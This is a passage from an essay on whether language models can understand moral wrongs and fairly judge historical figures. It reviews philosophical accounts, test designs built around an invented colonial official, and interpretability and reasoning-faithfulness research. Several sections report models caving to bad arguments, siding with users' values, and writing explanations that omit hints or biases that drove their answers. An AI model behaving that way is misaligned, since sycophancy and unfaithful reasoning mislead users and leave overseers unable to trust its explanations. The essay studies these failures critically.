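Hills also thinks people can understand why something is true without knowing why. Imagine a school whose history textbooks are full of errors, except for one accurate copy. The pupil who happens to get that copy reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills says the pupil doesn't know why Stalin was evil, because she could easily have been given a false account. But Hills thinks the pupil does understand why, because she drew the right conclusion from the right reason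 and could do the same in similar cases.

### Understanding as knowledge

Paulina Sliwa thinks moral understanding is simply moral knowledge. On her account, someone understands why an act is wrong if she knows enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sliwa points out that it sounds odd to say you understand why Stalin was evil but don't know why he was. In her view, the lucky pupil has shown a general capacity for moral understanding, and we mistake that capacity for understanding in the particular case.

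Sliwa explains the difference between Mary and Eleanor by how much each knows. Farming can be cruel because the stalls are filthy, the feed is wrong, farmers take the young from their mothers, or the slaughter is painful. Mary knows which of these happen, while Eleanor knows only that something of the kind does.

Critics reply that someone can accept any number of true statements about a mathematical proof and still not see why it works. Sliwa answers that someone can accept a sentence without learning everything the speaker knows. A doctor who hears that a friend died of small cell carcinoma can rule out other kinds of lung cancer, while someone with no medical training may only be able to rule out a heart attack or a car crash. But Sliwa thinks Eleanor could come to understand what Mary understands after enough conversations.

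She also thinks people can understand a wrong without being able to explain it. Before "stalking" became a common word in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her but struggled to convey it. This seems right. An enslaved man who could not have debated natural rights with Jefferson may have understood what was wrong with slavery better than Jefferson did.

### What a good explanation says about a model

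A model that explains well why slavery was wrong gives some evidence that it has one of the six abilities on Hills's list, the ability to explain, but little evidence that it has the others. Even the evidence that it can explain is weak, because people have published thousands of such explanations. How the model handled an unfamiliar case would tell us more. A model with all six abilities would seem to understand on Hills's account, since her list mentions neither feelings nor consciousness. Someone could still object that only a being with beliefs can really follow an explanation or draw a conclusion.

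Sliwa's account is more favorable to language models in one way, because it allows people to gain understanding from what others tell them. A model could therefore qualify even though it learned everything from human writing. But her account also requires knowledge, which on the usual view requires belief. If a model has no beliefs, it would not understand Stalin's crimes even if it explained them perfectly.

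Hills and Sliwa agree that people who understand a wrong can usually recognise it in new cases. Hills thinks this ability is part of understanding, while Sliwa thinks it comes from knowing a lot. New cases are therefore a useful test of understanding on both accounts.

### The objection that models only predict text

Many sceptics argue that a language model can't understand morality because it only predicts words. "What we are seeing is not moral reasoning," the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*.

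The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning connects words to something outside language. By the same reasoning, a model might learn which words go with "cruelty" without connecting any of them to pain.

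This argument is stronger for some moral ideas than for others. People learn what pain is by feeling it, but they learn what a promise, a theft or a betrayal is largely from how these relate to other ideas, and texts describe those relations in great detail. Many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, not only from text. And knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't tell us what it learned in order to do so. For example, one good way to predict the end of a careful essay about an unfamiliar official is to follow the essay's argument.

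John Searle's 1980 argument applies to computer programs in general. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position. His critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

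If Searle is right, no set of answers could show that a machine understands why the killings in Beijing were wrong. But his argument gives us no reason to expect the machine's answers to be bad, since the replies from his Chinese room are as good as a Chinese speaker's. A user who only wants to know whether a model's verdicts on historical figures are reliable does not need to decide whether Searle is right.

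### Whether a model responds to moral reasons

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that current AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. She considers theories on which a system has beliefs if we can best make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having them, and theories on which it must have internal states that represent the world in the right way. She argues that existing systems fail on both.

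Semler also argues that AI systems such as ChatGPT respond to moral reasons only minimally. Her example is ChatGPT declining to produce racist stereotypes. It may say that racism is wrong, but she thinks it declines because the people who rated its answers during post-training gave racist ones low marks. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one, and she thinks all of ChatGPT's reasons are like his.

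One reply is that children also learn morality partly from praise and scolding. Semler accepts this, but says that children later learn to reflect on moral principles and criticise them, and she doubts that systems trained this way can do so. She may be right, but how a system was trained can't settle the matter. A man who first avoided sexist jokes to escape disapproval may later understand what is wrong with them. We could find out by seeing whether he still avoids them among people who would laugh.

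Researchers could test a model in a similar way, by having a user make clear that he admires a historical figure and wants to hear the figure's actions excused. There is some reason to expect that the model would go along. IBM Think describes a study by Anthropic of more than 300,000 conversations with Claude, in which the model usually supported the user's values and often repeated the user's words for them. It strongly resisted a request in only about 3% of conversations. Much of this support may be harmless, since someone who asks for help with a community project doesn't need an argument about whether community matters. But the study doesn't show how Claude responds when a user wants it to excuse a massacre.

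Semler also argues that language models only appear to have the abilities on Hills's list, especially those that involve similar cases. She cites an experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) in which models often gave up correct answers when users objected with bad arguments. A model that condemned Jefferson's slaveholding and then withdrew the verdict when told "everyone did it" would have a poor grasp of its own reasons. She is unimpressed that GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students on a questionnaire about moral development, because the theory behind the questionnaire is famous and the supposedly new dilemmas resembled well-known ones.

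Much of her other evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024 that failed at long multiplication, logic puzzles and planning. Current models are far better at such tasks, so this part of her case is now weaker. Her argument about the sexist joke doesn't depend on this evidence, because a system could reason very well and still care only about approval.

### Whether a judge must be moved

*Machines and Moral Judgment*, an essay by Sparks, is about what it would take to build machines that make moral judgments. It starts from the idea that these judgments are like beliefs because we try to get them right, and like desires because they move us to act. Sparks thinks they also require "reflective distance", the ability to step back from any aim and ask whether it would be good to pursue it. Someone who mechanically treated every moral question as a question about maximising happiness would lack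 this distance, because they could never ask whether maximising happiness was the right thing to do.

According to Sparks, an AI system trained to maximise a fixed reward would lack it too, as would one trained to predict people's moral judgments. He warns that the second kind could freeze the moral opinions of one time and place. That is a serious objection to a machine that judges the past, because a machine trained on today's writing might overlook whatever people will later condemn in us. But Sparks sees no reason to think a machine could never make moral judgments.

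Motivation seems less important than reflective distance when the person being judged is dead. Someone with severe depression may feel no urge to do anything about slavery, past or present, and still judge correctly that Jefferson did wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (*Beyond Verdicts*, 2026) likewise separate understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and think current models understand far more about morality than their behaviour reflects. Sparks could reply that such models only know what people call wrong, and don't make moral judgments in his sense. But a model that knew this and could also question the standard it was using would have most of what it needs to judge historical figures.

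### Whether a judge must feel

Another objection is that moral understanding requires feeling, or at least consciousness. Perhaps nobody can grasp why torture is wrong without knowing what pain is like. Sliwa's account gives this some support, because she thinks first-hand experience can teach people things about a wrong that are hard to put into words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating models as people, makes the related claim that if moral competence requires being capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models are not morally competent.

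Semler, however, denies that moral agency requires consciousness. She argues that some mechanism other than feeling could drive a system to act morally, so she does not count a lack of consciousness against AI systems being moral agents. She does think this lack would keep them out of some roles in the moral community.

Historians write well about famines they never lived through, so a judge doesn't need to have experienced a famine. But those historians have been hungry, and can imagine something worse. A model may have no experience to start from, and must rely on what survivors wrote. That could leave it with a poor sense of how bad starvation is. It is less clear why a lack of experience should prevent the model from recognising that it is wrong to starve people, or that an official who did so knowingly is more to blame than one who did so by mistake.

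### Judging understanding by what it does

Functionalists answer several of these objections together. They hold that a state counts as mental because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a system understands why slavery was wrong if it has an internal state that takes in the relevant facts, connects them to reasons, and guides its verdicts across new cases. Semler herself uses a functionalist approach. She thinks an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, and disputes only whether existing systems perform the necessary functions.

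The philosopher Ned Block raised a problem for accounts of understanding that consider only behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores an enormous list of sensible replies and looks up the right one each time. It would talk intelligently, but hardly anyone would say that it understood anything. Functionalists can agree, because looking up a reply is a different process from reasoning. In practice no machine could store a reply for every possible case, so good answers to many new cases are evidence that a model is doing more than looking up replies. But the model could still be using a mixture of stored arguments and shallow patterns, and its answers alone might not reveal this.

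Zhu and Lazar make a more modest reply to the sceptics, arguing only that models perform better than critics report and leaving open whether good performance amounts to genuine competence. They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They argue that models' high scores for writing rubrics show the first two abilities, and that their work on the human rubrics supports the third and, in part, the fourth.

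The evidence is thinner for the last two, since a rubric mainly lists considerations. RIET Lab also found that critics may be underrating models. It tested 12 leading models on applying moral principles, and its follow-up experiments suggested that much of their low scores came from the answer format and the task's framing. A score that depends on the answer format, whether low or high, doesn't show how well a model reasons.

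### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from what the speaker says.

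*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the three difficulties that Haas and colleagues see in testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text. The worry, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* puts it, is that a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are absent from the training text and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case so odd that the training text is unlikely to discuss it.

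Another difficulty is that moral questions depend on many considerations, mixed with details that don't matter. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues propose changing details of both kinds to see which of them affect the answer. They would also repeat the same question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was multiple-choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* similarly reports that, in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, very small changes to how the prompts labelled things could change the moral preferences that models seemed to have. The models it tested included Llama 2, which is now old.

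The remaining difficulty is pluralism, because moral norms vary between cultures and a model can answer from several incompatible points of view without settling on any of them. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. May doesn't believe current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

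Snoswell and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a survey of 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one of the papers tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the opinion of paid volunteers. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and none checked whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications. In nearly all the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues say that picking out these facts is 99% of the work, so the models were tested only on the rest.

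They would give models the long, untidy information that someone in the situation would have, and see whether the models notice that a moral question has come up. They see a step in this direction in the work of Kilov and colleagues, who hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They would also test whether a model realises that it needs more information, which only three of the 69 papers did. For justifications, they suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each step. They also want researchers to use existing methods for checking whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer.

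Because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether it is reasonable. A reasonable judge avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, justifies its verdicts with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This is a good standard for judging Truman's decision. It would be too lenient if applied to every historical figure, because some questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, have a correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues allow for this by making an exception for extreme cases.

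Seth Lazar co-wrote both *Beyond Verdicts* and the more optimistic paper with Zhu. The two papers are compatible, because existing tests could understate how well models perform and still fail to show that the models are competent.

### Why famous figures make poor tests

Truman, Jefferson and Chamberlain are bad test cases for competence, because a model can recall what people have said about them. Its training text probably contains Stimson's defence of the bombing, Anscombe's attack on it, and many student essays comparing the two. A model that writes "Truman used civilian deaths as a means" may have worked this out from the plan to bomb houses around a war plant, or it may be paraphrasing one of those essays. Even Hills's requirement that people explain a verdict in their own words helps little, because models are very good at rewording.

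It is also harder to test a model by changing the facts when the figure is famous. Suppose a researcher tells a model to assume that Hitler had promised Chamberlain nothing, and asks again whether the Munich agreement was wrong. The model may still answer as if Hitler had made the promise, because so many texts mention it. If the verdict stays the same, we can't tell whether the promise had no bearing on it or the model failed to follow the instruction.

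A researcher could disguise a famous person by changing the name, place and date but keeping the rest of the record. If a model condemned Jefferson but excused a disguised planter with the same debts, slaves and essays against slavery, Jefferson's reputation would probably explain part of the first verdict. The model might still recognise Jefferson, since few planters wrote that they trembled for their country, but a researcher could avoid this problem by inventing a person instead.

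### An invented official of 1840

In 1840 Thomas Hale runs a district in a British colony. The colonial government is short of money, and Hale sells the district's stored grain for export. The crops are already dying, and he has read letters from three villages saying so. After the ship sails, 400 people starve. The researcher asks a model whether the sale was wrong and how far Hale is to blame, then repeats the questions in new sessions, changing one detail each time.

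The first change is to what Hale knew. The letters now reach him a month after the ship has sailed, and the last report he saw described a good harvest. The model should blame him much less, perhaps not at all, because he made an honest mistake about the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether the sale was still wrong, since some judge an act by the actual facts and others by the evidence the person had. A model could reasonably take either view if it said which. In another version, Hale has told his clerk to keep bad news from him, and the letters lie unopened on his desk. He is just as ignorant, but the model should still blame him, because he chose not to know.

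Answers would be harder to grade if Hale's moral beliefs were changed. Suppose he read the letters but sincerely believed, like everyone he had ever met, that a government owes nothing to the starving. Rosen might excuse him and Harman would not, so either verdict could be reasonable.

Next the researcher restores the original letters and changes only Hale's rank. He is now a junior officer, and the governor has ordered him to sign for the sale. If he refuses, he will lose his post and someone else will sign the same day. Hale should now get less of the blame, and the governor much of it, because Hale has less power to prevent the deaths. He still deserves some blame, since he knew about the crops and could have warned the governor. Rank matters only because it affects his powers and duties. If the researcher gave him a grander title with the same powers and duties, the verdict should not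 change.

Finally, the researcher changes only the name, from Thomas Hale to Henry Marsh. The verdict should stay the same. A name suggesting that the official was recruited from the colonised population would make the test less clean, because the model might infer that he had less power. If the researcher used such a name, the description would have to state his powers explicitly, and any remaining difference in the verdict would then look like prejudice. Calling him Charles Trevelyan, after the Treasury official who oversaw relief during the Irish famine, would also be a mistake, because the model might then judge the real man.

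| What changes | Effect on his blame |
|---|---|
| The letters arrive too late | Much less |
| He told his clerk to hide bad news | Still substantial |
| He is a junior officer under orders | Less, with much of it moving to the governor |
| He has a grander title but the same powers and duties | None |
| He has a different name | None |

Models vary their answers from one session to the next, so the researcher would need to ask about each version many times. Suppose the model rates blame from 0 to 10, and Hale averages 8.1 when he has read the letters and 2.4 when they arrive too late. If Henry Marsh, who has also read them, averages 8.0, the rating depends on what the man knew and hardly at all on his name. If Marsh averages 5.5, the name affects the rating nearly half as much as whether he knew that people would starve, and the model's good explanation of Hale's guilt can't be the whole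 basis for its verdict.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models keep identifying the same morally relevant features after changes that should make no moral difference. This avoids having one model grade another, which the paper compares to students marking each other's homework. But a model can pass that kind of test by being rigid. One that blamed every colonial official equally would give the same verdict if Hale's name were different, as it should, but also if the letters had arrived on a different date, which should matter. The test of Hale therefore needs both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't.

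The researcher could then move to a case that looks different, such as a mill owner whose boiler explodes after an engineer has warned him about it. If a model blamed Hale because he had read the letters, its judgment of the mill owner should depend on whether he had read the engineer's report. This comes close to what Hills means by drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The researcher could also meet the demands of Snoswell and colleagues by replacing the short description of Hale with 200 pages of his office correspondence, with the three letters mixed in among complaints about roads and pay.

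A model that passed all of this would have given much better evidence of competence than one that wrote a fine essay on Truman. Semler could still object that the model had learned which answers people approve of, and the researcher could partly answer her by adding a user who plainly wants Hale excused. The model might still have linked unheeded warnings with guilt because stories often do, without considering what Hale could have done about the crops. Further changes to the case would make that less likely, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out how it had reached its judgment.

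## What the inner workings of models show about their moral judgments

Two models could have different reasons for giving the same answers about Thomas Hale, the invented official who sold grain while his district starved. A researcher can only try so many versions of the case, so the answers alone may never reveal the difference. A model's internal activity may show whether its verdicts depend on the relevant considerations, as moral competence requires, though it won't show whether the model has beliefs or feelings.

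### Probes and interventions

A language model represents each word or piece of a word in a text as a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. In a small model such as OLMo-2 1B, each list has 2,048 numbers. The model predicts the next word from the list for the last word or piece, so earlier text can affect the prediction only by changing that list.

A probe is a simple formula that tests whether a concept can be read from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If a list contained only the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.8, 0.1 and −0.4, the score would be 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.3. A positive score might mean that the sentence describes harm. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled sentences, then test it on new ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and the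 lists for sentences about harm tend to lie further along it.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs to see whether its answer changes. They can remove a direction, add more of it, or copy activity from one run into another. For example, they could run a model on the version of Hale's case in which he read the letters in time, but copy in one part's activity from the version in which the letters arrived too late. If the model then blamed Hale less, that part would carry information that affects blame. If the answer stayed the same, the part might be irrelevant, or another part might be doing the same job.

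### Moral categories inside models

Researchers have mostly looked for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, someone who condemns Truman for killing children is appealing mainly to care, while someone who says he owed protection to his own soldiers is appealing partly to loyalty.

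Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these five categories in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each category, they averaged each model's internal activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had sorted by category, without the labels, and measured how far the activity for each post lay along each direction.

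In the seven models that had not yet been through post-training, the directions separated the posts in all 35 combinations of model and category, though some of the differences were small. By one measure, a post from the right category outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every combination, where chance would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also took each result from the layer with the greatest separation, which makes the results look somewhat stronger. Still, the categories must have come from learning to predict human writing, since these models had learned nothing else. Post-training made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but made all five categories harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

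Yu and colleagues also added a category's direction to a model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers about that category rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The same interventions shifted answers about political ideology.

If these results are sound, models have separate moral categories that affect what they say about values. Yu and colleagues conclude that models do more than mimic moral language. I think this goes too far, because a good mimic would also need to tell talk of care from talk of authority. Pushing a model towards care may make it agree that compassion matters, but that wouldn't show that care is its reason for condemning anything when nobody is pushing it.

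*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how such categories relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes for the same five categories and liberty on three models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones on similar topics. All six were perfectly accurate at their best layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, so a probe with a true accuracy of 79% could have achieved the same result.

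The angles between the directions are more informative. If a model had only a general signal for moral subjects, the six directions would nearly coincide, and their cosine, a measure of how closely two directions align, would be close to 1. Unrelated directions would be at right angles, with a cosine of 0. In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral properties, including tense, grammar and topic, averaged 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. The moral categories therefore seem distinct but related. They may share only emotional charge, and Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that would test this but did not run it.

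Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two categories conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay within the space defined by its two categories, compared with about 4% for unrelated pairs of categories. Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the remainder as the model representing the conflict itself. That would matter for a case like Truman's, where the judge has to keep two strong considerations in mind. But Reblitz-Richardson also says that much of the remainder probably reflects writing style, because the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements.

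### Whether models have separate machinery for moral judgment

A part of a model that responds to moral sentences may not be responding to what makes them moral. "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, requires a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part that affects how the model completes this sentence could be responding to any of these three things. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separated them in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*.

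The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, and kept 227 pairs after five people checked them without knowing what results the researchers expected. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting a tent before a camping trip or forgetting to), manners (greeting a party's host or avoiding them), taste, or the use of evidence. A final group describes good and bad things, with no judgment of anyone's conduct.

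Liga and colleagues had already used other moral phrases to pick out ten attention heads in each model that seemed related to morality. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each new pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for the better phrase. They then measured how far this moved the model towards words such as "good" and "justified" and away from words such as "wrong".

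The ten heads were general-purpose. Heads that specialised in morality would produce a much larger share of the total effect of all heads on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, the heads also contributed just as much when nobody's conduct was in question, as in winning or losing a raffle.

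The models use these heads. When Liga and colleagues disabled them, the models lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their preference for the better phrase, on both moral and non-moral pairs. On 400 sentences from an existing ethics test, the models lost 37% to 39% of the difference they showed between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% when the researchers disabled ten random heads.

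Liga and colleagues also examined "features", which are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from a model. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral ones, and nearly inactive on moral phrases without the word. A researcher who tested only prompts ending in "morally" could easily have mistaken these features for a moral concept. Yu and colleagues guard against part of this problem by using breaches of social convention as a comparison and testing their directions on ordinary posts.

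The models still identified which matters were moral. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the right standard 81% to 92% of the time. But this information contributed little to the verdict. In seven of the eight smallest models, interfering with the direction that encodes it weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2% to 11%.

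This doesn't show that the models lack moral understanding. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general capacity for evaluating conduct, and people could understand what is wrong with mocking a child even if they use a general one. A more specific concern is that if the same heads respond to a lost raffle and to cruelty, a model might confuse how badly something turned out with how badly someone acted, and so judge Chamberlain unfairly. Liga and colleagues did not test this, and a larger model may distinguish the two in other parts of its network. They studied small models that completed short phrases and wrote no explanations. When the task was instead to choose between two labelled options, only about half the models clearly depended on these heads.

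### Why a readable concept may not be the model's reason

Information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier, which works much like a probe, on the output of the ten heads. In 83% of cases it correctly identified which of the five standards a pair involved, but it did equally well on ten heads chosen at random. The information was therefore available almost everywhere, including in heads that had little effect on the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson makes the same point about the six moral probes, which show where information is readable but not that the model uses it.

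A probe can also find categories that aren't the main way a model's activity varies. The probes found real differences between the six moral categories, but when Reblitz-Richardson grouped one model's activity without using the labels, the groups hardly matched those categories, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a probe can read from a model's activity whether Hale knew that the crops were dying. To test whether the model uses this information to judge him, a researcher could replace the activity for "he knew" with the activity for "he did not know" and leave the text unchanged. If Hale's blame rating then fell from 8.1 to about 2.4, its level when the letters arrived too late, the verdict would depend on that representation.

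Even then, the model might be using it for a bad reason, such as linking warnings with guilt in any story. The researcher could make the same replacement in a version where Hale knew about the crops but had no power to stop the sale. His knowledge should matter much less there, because he could do little with it. If the replacement lowered his blame just as much, the model would be missing the connection between knowing about a danger and being able to prevent it. The probes and interventions in these three studies do not test for this kind of connection. The studies used short invented scenarios, sentences and online posts, and examined no verdicts on historical figures.

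### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems a much easier way to find out how they reached a verdict. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026) turns this into two testable conditions: the reasoning and the answer must take the same side, and changing the reasoning must change what the model writes next.

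In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 13 models gave with the choices they made in more than 600 answers to six well-known dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which ranks moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. AI graders put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of adults' reasoning. Reasons and choices were generally associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often used higher-stage principles to justify choices that the graders placed at a lower stage.

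That mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg ranked people's reasons, not their choices. Someone at any stage might decide for or against stealing the drug. A perfect match would not prove faithfulness either, since a model could choose an answer first and then write reasons to fit it.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found that whether models wrote out their reasoning before or after choosing affected their choices. They used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one about 79% of the time if they reasoned first, but 64% if they chose first.

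Models also cited outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, more often when they gave their reasons after choosing. On average, about 62% of those reasons concerned outcomes, compared with about 53% of the reasons they gave before choosing. The reasons they gave beforehand predicted their choices better. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given afterwards may serve to meet an expectation that models explain themselves. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers compared how often each model gave each reason overall with how often it saved the larger group. They don't claim to have shown what caused any particular choice.

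If a chatbot answers "Yes, Truman was wrong" and the user then asks why, the explanation can't have produced the verdict, because the model wrote the verdict first. The same considerations may have influenced the verdict inside the model, but the explanation alone doesn't show this.

Researchers can test the influence of reasoning more directly by changing it. *RFEval* gives a model different reasoning and checks whether its answer or further reasoning changes position. But a model can follow the written reasoning and still be influenced by something that reasoning leaves out.

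Several experiments on non-moral questions have found such hidden influences. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 usually did not mention a hint that had changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar behaviour in 15 leading models without planting any hints. Models sometimes altered the facts between two versions of a question so that each answer seemed justified. Probes suggested that the bias was partly present before the reasoning began. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may explain their answers more or less faithfully.

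Hidden influences of this kind could easily affect verdicts on historical figures. If a model judges Deng Xiaoping more kindly in Chinese than in English, its explanation will probably mention economic growth or the killings of 1989, but not the language of the question. Each reason might be true and relevant, but the explanation would still leave out part of what produced the verdict.

A model's written reasoning is likely to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer. *MoReBench* acknowledges that the faithfulness of written reasoning is still debated, but cites evidence that it can contain useful information, particularly on hard tasks that require a working memory, much as people need paper for long division. It says moral reasoning is arguably such a task, because the model has to find the considerations, weigh them and reach a conclusion. That seems plausible when a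 model judges an obscure official from 200 pages of correspondence, but less so when it judges Truman, because it can probably produce a familiar verdict on him without writing any reasoning. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only a little more stable.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that what an explanation should reveal depends partly on its purpose, and gives the example of notices that tell people why a bank refused them credit. A user who asks a model to judge Jefferson mainly needs to know which facts would change the verdict.

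### How people explain their own verdicts

People also give reasons that did not produce their judgments. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position had affected their choice.

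Moral opinions have the same problem. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall and colleagues asked people in Sweden how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop Moral Foundations Theory, has argued that moral judgment usually begins with a quick intuition, and people then look for reasons to support it, much as a lawyer defends a client.

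So it would be unfair to say that a model can't judge Truman merely because its explanation is partly constructed after the fact. But the comparison with people doesn't make the model's explanation more reliable. People have a history outside the conversation. We can ask whether someone who condemns the bombing of Hiroshima also condemned other attacks on civilians, including those by their own side, and whether they kept to that view when they had something to lose. A chatbot's user usually sees one answer, and the chatbot might give different reasons in another session.

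An explanation written after a decision can still contain a good argument. Stimson published his defence of the atomic bombings a year and a half later, and readers can check his casualty figures and his claims about the alternatives whatever his motives for writing. Historians compare the article with his diary and memoranda from 1945 to find out whether those were his reasons at the time. They cannot rerun his decision without the casualty estimates. When a model judges the bombings, researchers can delete the estimates from its reasoning, let it finish many times, and count how often the verdict changes.

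## When people may rely on a machine's moral verdict

Suppose researchers found that a model's verdicts on historical figures were nearly always right, and that it reached them for good reasons. A reader who asked whether Chamberlain was wrong to sign the Munich agreement could then accept the answer, as she accepts a weather forecast without studying meteorology. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, which means believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so. They disagree about whether adults should form moral beliefs this way, even when the source is reliable.

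### The "Google Morals" thought experiment

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. Someone who wonders whether to eat a steak types in the question and gets the answer. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but Howell and many others feel that something is wrong with depending on one for moral beliefs. Rice University's *A natural fit* reports that he now sees such an app as a real prospect.

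One explanation is that we couldn't be sure the app was right. Howell thinks this can't be the full explanation, and gives the example of a man who has lost his memory. If the man discovers he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But it seems odd for him to adopt the belief that abortion is wrong just because he discovers he once held it. Yet he has no more reason to distrust his past self about abortion than to distrust his judgment now.

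Howell accepts that people should often defer, but thinks that needing to shows a shortcoming in the person. In his view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. A reader who learns from an app that Chamberlain betrayed the Czechoslovaks may be right, but feel nothing about it and not connect it to her views on other broken promises.

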